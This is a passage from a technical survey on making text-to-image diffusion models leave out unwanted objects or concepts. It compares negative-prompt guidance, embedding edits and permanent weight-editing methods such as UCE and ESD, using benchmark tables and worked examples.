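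The keys have to keep their sign. When the researchers instead multiplied the negative prompt's entire embeddings by −α before passing them to the generator, this had almost no effect. They think this is probably because a reversed key attracts attention from the regions least like the concept, so the suppression is applied in the wrong places. The result also suggests that a text encoder could not exclude glasses simply by adding the opposite of the "glasses" vector to the sequence.

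In generators with joint attention, the flipped values would also reach the text tokens. Value Sign Flip prevents this by keeping two copies of the negative prompt. An ordinary copy passes through the layers as usual, and only the image can attend to the flipped copy.

The next table shows results for the 200 difficult requests, with two pictures per request. All rows except the last use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a few-step model. A vision-language model judged the pictures.

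| Method | Excluded part absent (%) | Main content correct (%) | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no negative prompt | 19.5 | 99.0 | 0.968 |
| NAG, original settings | 22.0 | 99.3 | 0.968 |
| NAG, stronger settings | 32.0 | 97.5 | 0.901 |
| NASA | 38.0 | 97.0 | 0.867 |
| Value Sign Flip, cautious | 42.0 | 98.0 | 0.986 |
| Value Sign Flip, strong | 54.5 | 87.0 | 0.952 |
| classifier-free guidance, 28 steps | 30.0 | 100.0 | 0.956 |

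In a small check, the model's labels for whether the part was absent matched human labels 85% of the time. People ranked the cautious version of Value Sign Flip well ahead of NAG and NASA, but they rated only 20 pictures per method.

GPT-4o did better than all of these methods, though it was given no negative prompt. When its ordinary prompt ended with "but with no" and the name of the part, the part was absent from 70.5% of its pictures. A system can therefore follow many such exclusions from the wording of the ordinary prompt alone.

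### Removing only the perpendicular part

Subtracting $Z^-$ can also remove things the user wants, because the outputs for "a painter outdoors" and "easel" overlap. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, subtract only the part of the negative output that is perpendicular to the positive one:

$$\hat Z=Z^+-\alpha\left[Z^--\frac{Z^-\cdot Z^+}{\lVert Z^+\rVert^2}\,Z^+\right]$$

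In two dimensions, let $Z^+$ be (1, 0) and $Z^-$ be (0.8, 0.6), with α = 4. Plain subtraction gives (−2.2, −2.4), which reverses the component along $Z^+$, the wanted direction. The orthogonal method first removes the overlap of (0.8, 0) from $Z^-$, leaving (0, 0.6). Subtracting four times this remainder from $Z^+$ gives (1, −2.4). The wanted component stays at 1 for any α.

The method acts on the part of joint attention that carries information from the text to the image. Both outputs use the same image features, so they refer to the same layout. When Ko and colleagues gave the negative prompt its own image features, they saw distortions in the shape of the excluded object, such as a handbag.

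Their benchmark has 200 pairs, each made up of a prompt and an object that FLUX.1-dev often adds when the prompt doesn't mention it, such as "A bathroom" and a bathtub or "A doctor" and a stethoscope. A vision-language model checked whether the object was absent, and agreed with human raters on 91% of 120 pictures. It also rated quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | FLUX.1-dev, 28 steps: object absent (%) | Quality | FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps: object absent (%) | Quality |
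|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt alone | 14.38 | 4.73 | 24.50 | 4.48 |
| prompt with "without X" added | 3.88 | 4.77 | 4.12 | 4.51 |
| classifier-free guidance with negative prompt | 71.12 | 3.91 | 31.38 | 2.46 |
| NASA | 66.62 | 4.29 | 66.38 | 4.07 |
| NAG | 66.62 | 4.66 | 58.25 | 4.45 |
| Value Sign Flip | 41.00 | 3.90 | 26.62 | 4.16 |
| orthogonal method | 86.88 | 4.63 | 85.25 | 4.39 |

The first two rows supply the neutral comparison that T2I-NSI lacks. FLUX.1-dev drew the object in about 86% of pictures when the prompt did not mention it, and in about 96% when the prompt said "without" it. "Without" made the object more common even though the 86% baseline left little room for an increase. On these prompts, users would do better to leave the object unmentioned. FLUX.1 takes its token embeddings from T5, so CLIP is unlikely to be the main cause.

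Classifier-free guidance works less well with few-step models. It removed the object from 71% of the 28-step model's pictures but only 31% of the four-step model's, and the quality score for the four-step pictures also fell to 2.46.

The orthogonal method did best in both models and in a test where 111 people selected the pictures that matched the prompt and left out the object. They selected 71% of the orthogonal method's pictures, compared with 46% for NAG and 36% for classifier-free guidance. Without the perpendicular step, the pictures deteriorated before the object disappeared.

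Value Sign Flip performed far worse here than in the study that introduced it. The benchmarks differ, since one removes essential parts and the other removes typical surroundings, and the method seems to depend heavily on its settings. On FLUX.1-schnell, its developers had to amplify the negative prompt's embedding. With that change, 41% of their pictures lacked the excluded part, compared with 22% with no negative prompt. Ko and colleagues could not find settings that worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Each study's new method beat its rivals on a benchmark made by the same team, so an independent comparison would be more reliable.

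These methods also slow generation by different amounts. FLUX.1-dev took 25.6 seconds per picture by itself, 29.5 with Value Sign Flip, 46.7 with the orthogonal method and 50.4 with classifier-free guidance.

The orthogonal results help separate the possible causes of failed exclusions. With its weights unchanged, FLUX.1-dev left out most of the objects it normally adds, so it can overcome the learned association between bathrooms and bathtubs. But the method suppresses the object in every layer for nearly the whole process. Even a text encoder that represented "without a bathtub" correctly might not suppress the bathtub strongly enough to overcome the association.

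A negative prompt also cannot express everything that a negated prompt can. For "a man without glasses next to a woman with glasses", the negative prompt "glasses" works against glasses on both people. For "a fruit not in a bowl", the negative prompt "bowl" would also remove a bowl beside the fruit, which the original prompt allows. In such cases, the system still has to work out from the sentence what the negation applies to.

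## Removing a concept from the embedding or from the model

Methods that suppress a concept through guidance or attention leave the prompt's vectors and the model's weights unchanged. Other methods edit either the vectors, which affects only that prompt, or the weights, which affects every later prompt. A model whose weights were edited so that it can no longer draw glasses also fails on "a man with glasses".

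### Shrinking what the closing vectors share

Setting the vector for "glasses" and the closing vectors to zero removed the glasses but often changed the rest of the picture. SuppressEOT, the method that Li and colleagues propose instead, tries to remove less. It places the vector for "glasses" and the 72 closing vectors side by side as the 73 columns of a matrix χ. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

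$$\chi=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in embedding space, the entries of $v_i$ show how much of that direction each column contains, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pattern. SuppressEOT replaces every singular value with

$$\hat\sigma=e^{-\sigma}\sigma$$

and rebuilds the 73 vectors. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.09, but a value of 5 becomes 0.03. The formula therefore keeps weak patterns and almost erases strong ones.

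The strong patterns contain what the columns have in common. Seventy-two identical columns of length ℓ would produce a single nonzero singular value of √72 × ℓ, or about 8.5ℓ. The closing vectors are nearly identical summaries of the prompt, including the glasses, and the vector for "glasses" adds to the same content. In example pictures, setting the two largest singular values to zero removed glasses or a beard, while setting the 70 smallest to zero left them in place.

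This shows that the large values encode the glasses, but they must also encode the man, because he is part of the summary too. He still appears in the picture mainly because SuppressEOT doesn't change the vector for "man". Multiplying the whole matrix by 0.1 instead of using the SVD changed other things in the picture, such as a man's hat.

Shrinking the singular values is also not enough by itself. Li and colleagues tested it on 100 ordinary COCO captions, with one object from each as the target. The detection score for the target fell only from 0.451 to 0.367. SuppressEOT therefore adds a second step. During the first 20 denoising steps, it adjusts the text vectors to minimize

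$$L=\lVert \hat A_{\text{keep}}-A_{\text{keep}}\rVert^2-0.5\,\lVert \hat A_{\text{remove}}-A_{\text{remove}}\rVert^2$$

Here *A* is a word's attention map with the original vectors, and *Â* is its map with the edited ones. The loss keeps the maps of the wanted words where they were and pushes the map of the unwanted word away from its original. With this step, the detection score fell to 0.132, so most of the improvement comes from the optimization rather than the SVD.

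The method works less well on long prompts. Even with the "glasses" vector and all the closing vectors set to zero, the detection score for glasses rose from 0.084 to 0.393 when eight descriptive words followed "a man without glasses". Self-attention can carry the concept into the vectors of words that come after "glasses", which the method doesn't edit.

Park and colleagues measured a much smaller benefit. On their prompts, SuppressEOT raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's TIFA score only from 0.460 to 0.484, and each picture took 6.6 times as long to generate. Their prompts include strongly associated pairs such as bakeries and bread, where the excluded object may be harder to remove than a typical object in a COCO caption.

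### Rebuilding the embedding from other prompts

Park and colleagues' method, DeRO (Decompose and Recompose), uses two sets of auxiliary prompts written by a language model. For "a bakery without bread", one set describes what to remove, as in "A bakery filled with freshly baked bread on display shelves". The other describes what to keep, as in "A clean bakery interior with organized display shelves". The instructions to the language model forbid words such as "without" in the second set, so those prompts have to describe what is in the scene.

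DeRO applies SVD to the embeddings of each set and keeps the strongest direction, since using more directions made the results less stable. Let $P_S$ be the projection onto the direction to keep, $P_B$ the projection onto the direction to remove, and *I* the operation that leaves a vector unchanged. From the original embedding *x*, DeRO computes

$$\hat x_{\text{sem}}=(I-P_B)\,P_S\,x,\qquad \hat x_{\text{style}}=P_S\,(I-P_B)\,x,\qquad \hat x=\hat x_{\text{sem}}+\hat x_{\text{style}}$$

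The two parts apply the same operations in opposite orders. Park and colleagues intend $\hat x_{\text{sem}}$ to preserve the wanted meaning and $\hat x_{\text{style}}$ to restore style that the removal would otherwise destroy.

Suppose the direction to keep is (1, 0), the direction to remove is (0.6, 0.8) and *x* is (1, 1). Then $\hat x_{\text{sem}}$ is (0.64, −0.48) and $\hat x_{\text{style}}$ is (0.16, 0). Their sum is (0.80, −0.48). The component along the direction to keep falls from 1 to 0.80, while the component along the direction to remove falls from 1.4 to about 0.10.

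The detailed algorithm differs from these equations in an important way. It first subtracts each set's average embedding, $\mu_S$ or $\mu_B$, and adds it back after projecting:

$$P_S(x)=\mu_S+v_S v_S^{\top}(x-\mu_S)$$

where $v_S$ is the direction to keep, and $P_B$ has the same form. Outside the two directions $v_S$ and $v_B$, the result is then

$$2\mu_S-\mu_B=\mu_B+2\,(\mu_S-\mu_B)$$

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance with a strength of 2, but applied to text vectors. The user's prompt affects the result only along two directions. Everything else comes from the auxiliary prompts, so DeRO is closer to writing a new prompt about clean shelves than to removing bread from the old one. Park and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to give the generator one of the "keep" prompts directly.

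The table gives the mean TIFA score over six negation words, and the score for "without" alone.

| Generator | Mean, unmodified | Mean, DeRO | "Without", unmodified | "Without", DeRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.460 | 0.595 | 0.166 | 0.458 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.512 | 0.610 | 0.250 | 0.372 |
| SDXL | 0.476 | 0.518 | 0.405 | 0.447 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.661 | 0.842 | 0.250 | 0.667 |

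On FLUX.1, Normalized Attention Guidance scored close to DeRO, with a mean of 0.826 and the same 0.667 on "without". DeRO's lead was clearer when 32 participants ranked pictures by how well they matched the prompt. DeRO received 54% of the points, Normalized Attention Guidance 35% and unmodified FLUX.1 12%. A method that always came first would have received 67%.

DeRO's results depend heavily on the auxiliary prompts. With prompts from the language model DeepSeek, the TIFA score ranged from 0.503 for noisy prompts chosen at random to 0.711 for manual prompts chosen for their similarity to the target. With Qwen, it ranged from 0.526 to 0.650. The difference between the highest and lowest DeepSeek scores is larger than DeRO's gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The projections add at most 3% to generation time, but every new exclusion needs its own auxiliary prompts.

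### One vector near the wanted concept and far from the excluded one

SpaceVLM also starts with a language model, which splits "A but not N" into two affirmative captions. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues argue that a single point cannot represent negation, so they begin with regions. Around the embedding of each caption, they draw a cap on the sphere of unit vectors that contains everything with a cosine of at least *t*. The target region lies inside A's cap but outside N's. To score pictures or generate them, the method uses one vector from the middle of that region:

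$$\hat d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_A-\frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_N$$

Here $e_A$ and $e_N$ are the two embeddings, θ is the angle between them, and α is the angle whose cosine is *t*. For *t* = 0.9 and two captions with a cosine of 0.8, the formula gives about 1.16$e_A$ − 0.21$e_N$. The new vector has a cosine of 0.99 with A and 0.72 with N, compared with 0.80 between A and N. Using regions therefore amounts to a simple subtraction, and the threshold sets its strength.

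Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues tested this vector on the 107 negated prompts from the NegationCLIP study, using GALIP, the generator that takes one text embedding. They used a vision-language model to check whether each picture showed the requested content and left out the excluded content.

| Text encoder | Both correct, original (%) | Both correct, SpaceVLM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 27.3 | 59.7 |
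| CoN-CLIP | 11.0 | 48.2 |
| NegCLIP | 23.7 | 59.8 |
| NegationCLIP | 44.5 | 58.6 |

With plain CLIP, subtracting the excluded concept outside the encoder raised the share of pictures without it from 28.5% to 60.9%, and nearly all the pictures kept the wanted content. With this subtraction, NegationCLIP's training on negated captions no longer gave it an advantage over plain CLIP.

The test doesn't cover generators that read token embeddings, but related work suggests that adding vectors can work there too. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) average the difference between pairs of descriptions, such as a smiling and a neutral person, to get a direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to the vectors of selected words makes a smile stronger or weaker without retraining the generator. Too large a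 multiple changes other attributes, and a direction for age taken from unbalanced examples also changed people's gender. Their examples move between two visible states, so they don't show whether such a direction can make an object disappear.

### Editing the text encoder

A permanent edit can begin in the text encoder. ReFACT, which Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, designed to update outdated facts, changes one matrix in Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP encoder. Besides self-attention, each layer of the encoder has a small network that processes every token's vector separately. ReFACT treats the last matrix *W* of that network as a store that returns a value *Wk* for each key *k*. To change the value for one key $k_*$ to $v_*$, it sets

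$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The key $k_*$ is the vector for the subject's last token, averaged over several prompts. The value $v_*$ is optimized so that the end-of-text vector for the edited phrase moves towards the one for the new meaning and away from those for other texts. The matrix *C* describes the keys that occur in ordinary text and is used to make the edit disturb them as little as possible.

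ReFACT replaces a concept instead of deleting it. After an edit that made apples look like avocados, the prompt "An apple and a lemon" produced an avocado and a lemon. An edit to "A cat" also affected "kitten". To exclude glasses, a user would have to specify what the word should produce instead.

Arad and colleagues tested ReFACT on two datasets, one with edits to default attributes, such as the color of roses, and one with edits to people's roles and the appearance of objects. The edit carried over to related prompts 88.0% of the time on the first dataset and 86.8% on the second. Nearby prompts that should not change kept their meaning 79.2% and 95.4% of the time, respectively, compared with 95.7% and 99.4% in the unedited model. Some edits to a facial feature turned the person into someone else.

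### Rewriting how the generator reads a word

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) leaves the encoder alone and changes the matrices that turn token embeddings into keys and values. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, start with a set *E* of concepts to edit and a set *P* to preserve. For each matrix, they look for new weights *W* that solve

$$\min_W\;\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

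The target $v_i^*$ is the old output for a different text. For an artist's name this might be "art", and for unsafe content it is the empty prompt. Since the objective is a sum of squares, setting its derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The calculation takes less than a minute and requires no training. *Empty SPACE* (2026) adds a version that also makes the edited matrix sparse, meaning that many of its entries are zero.

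A two-dimensional example shows how such an edit can affect other concepts. Let the old matrix leave every vector unchanged. Suppose the edit must send "glasses", (1, 0), to (0, 0) and preserve "hat", (0.6, 0.8). Only one matrix does both:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix weakens an unlisted neighbour at (0.8, 0.6) by turning it into (0.45, 0.6). It also turns (0, 1), which had nothing in common with "glasses", into (0.75, 1). A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so it has more room to separate concepts, but the same matrix still has to work for every word.

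Across ten object classes in UCE's own tests, erasing a class reduced a classifier's recognition of it in the generated pictures from 78.2% to 2.6%. Recognition of the other nine classes stayed about the same, at 79.8%, even though none was on a preserve list. Erasing 100 artists at once did little harm to general image quality, but erasing 500 lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.3 to 21.1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a later method, EMCID, that scales to more than 1,000 edits.

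### Training the generator to avoid a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) builds negative guidance into the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, make two copies of the generator and freeze one of them. They then train the other so that its noise prediction for the concept *c* matches

$$\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]$$

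where θ* marks the frozen copy and η is the strength. In the invented guidance example, the push towards glasses was 0.1 for the empty prompt and 1.0 for "glasses". With η = 1, the training target is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the word "glasses" now pushes away from glasses. The method needs no photographs, only the concept's name.

The result depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and mainly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u trains the generator's other layers, and can suppress the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so it suits a case like removing bread from images of "a bakery". When the target was Van Gogh's style, ESD-x left other artists' styles almost unchanged, while ESD-u also removed features of his style from them.

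ESD has the same drawback as other methods with a constant guidance strength, which is that it keeps steering the image away from the concept after the concept is gone. *Obliviate* (2026) uses a similar objective for autoregressive generators, which produce a picture piece by piece. Raising the guidance strength usually improved removal, but it markedly reduced image quality in the generator EMU3-GEN.

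### Damage to related concepts

ESD's target does not cover neighbouring concepts, as *CRCE* (2025) points out. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage for six methods with 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red metallic chair". The table shows, for four of the methods, how often CLIP recognised the concept in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. RECE repeats UCE's kind of edit to catch embeddings that still produce the concept. AdvUnlearn trains a model to resist attempts to bring the concept back.

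| Method | Erased concepts still recognised (%) | Other concepts recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |

These losses are much larger than those in UCE's own tests, which used ten largely unrelated classes, such as churches, golf balls and French horns. The new prompts include concepts similar to the erased one, and Saha and colleagues found that the most similar concepts were affected most. For instance, erasing "red car" affected "red bus".

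The edits also left behind things they should have removed. After a broad category such as "vehicle" was erased, members such as cars still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories. Attributes of an erased object could also move to another object in the same prompt. With "couch" erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. Such leakage increased by 17% to 26%, depending on the method.

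When developers erase several concepts one after another, the edits can interfere with each other. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) addresses this problem. For a single broad concept, however, Saha and colleagues found that erasing its members one at a time worked better than erasing them all at once.

### Temporary and permanent removal

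| Method | What it changes | Applies to | What it must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuppressEOT | word and closing vectors | one prompt | the word to remove |
| DeRO | the prompt's embedding | one prompt | auxiliary prompts with and without the concept |
| SpaceVLM | the pooled embedding | one prompt | the wanted and excluded parts |
| ReFACT | one matrix in the text encoder | every prompt | the concept and a replacement |
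| UCE | key and value matrices | every prompt | the concept, a replacement and, optionally, concepts to preserve |
| ESD | cross-attention or other generator layers | every prompt | the concept |

Like negative prompts, these methods rely on a person or a language model to identify the excluded concept, so their success is not evidence that the encoder represents "without" correctly.

Editing the embedding suits an ordinary request better, because the model can still draw the concept afterward. Someone who wants a man without glasses in one picture may want glasses in the next. A permanent edit to the model suits a developer who never wants a certain style or type of content to appear. It also protects against users who have the weights and could switch off a filter or a negative prompt.

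Editing the embedding can remove a concept more completely than permanently editing the model. Li and colleagues compared both approaches on 50 captions that mention cars. The detection score for cars was 0.664 in unmodified Stable Diffusion and 0.513 with a negative prompt. It was 0.222 with ESD and 0.094 with Concept Ablation, which both retrain the generator, and 0.042 with SuppressEOT, which edits the embedding. Li and colleagues developed SuppressEOT, and their comparison covers only one type of object, which every method could handle.

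### What a successful edit shows about where a concept is stored

Edits to the prompt's vectors, the encoder, the cross-attention matrices or the generator's other layers can each keep an object out of the picture. Since edits in all these places can work, a successful one doesn't show that the model stores the object in the edited part. It shows only that the model uses that part to turn the word into a picture. The generator may still contain information about what the object looks like.

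Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* with ten objects and three art styles. After a UCE edit, a classifier found the concept in only 4.4% of the pictures generated from prompts that named it. But when the original model drew the first 5 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture, the figure rose to 42.7%. With ten steps from the original model it was 62.1%, compared with 78.0% when the original model drew the whole picture. UCE had mostly cut the link between the word and the concept, while the rest of the generator could still complete an unfinished object.

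A cruder method, which trains the generator directly to make the concept less likely, held up much better, producing the concept in only 1.1% of pictures after five steps from the original model. But its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2%, against 75.0% for UCE. Lu and colleagues also found that methods that removed a concept more thoroughly tended to do more damage elsewhere.

The best place to edit the text encoder doesn't clearly show where a concept is stored either. ReFACT generally worked best in layer 7 or layer 9, depending on the dataset, and in lower layers for facial expressions. Causal tracing had pointed to the first self-attention layer for objects, so the two methods favor different layers, much as they did in the language model GPT-J. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn was more resistant to attempts to recover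 an erased concept when it edited the text encoder than when it edited the generator. That could simply be because every prompt passes through the encoder.

When a prompt excludes an object, the knowledge of it that remains in the generator matters most if the scene itself suggests the object. The ESD paper compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had "car" in its prompt. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, but self-attention within the picture contributed in both cases. Similarly, if a prompt asks for a bakery without bread, layers that don't take the text as input could still add the bread. DeRO's results on FLUX.1 show that new text vectors can often prevent this without any change to the weights. These vectors may work less by excluding bread than by describing clean, empty shelves where it would have been.
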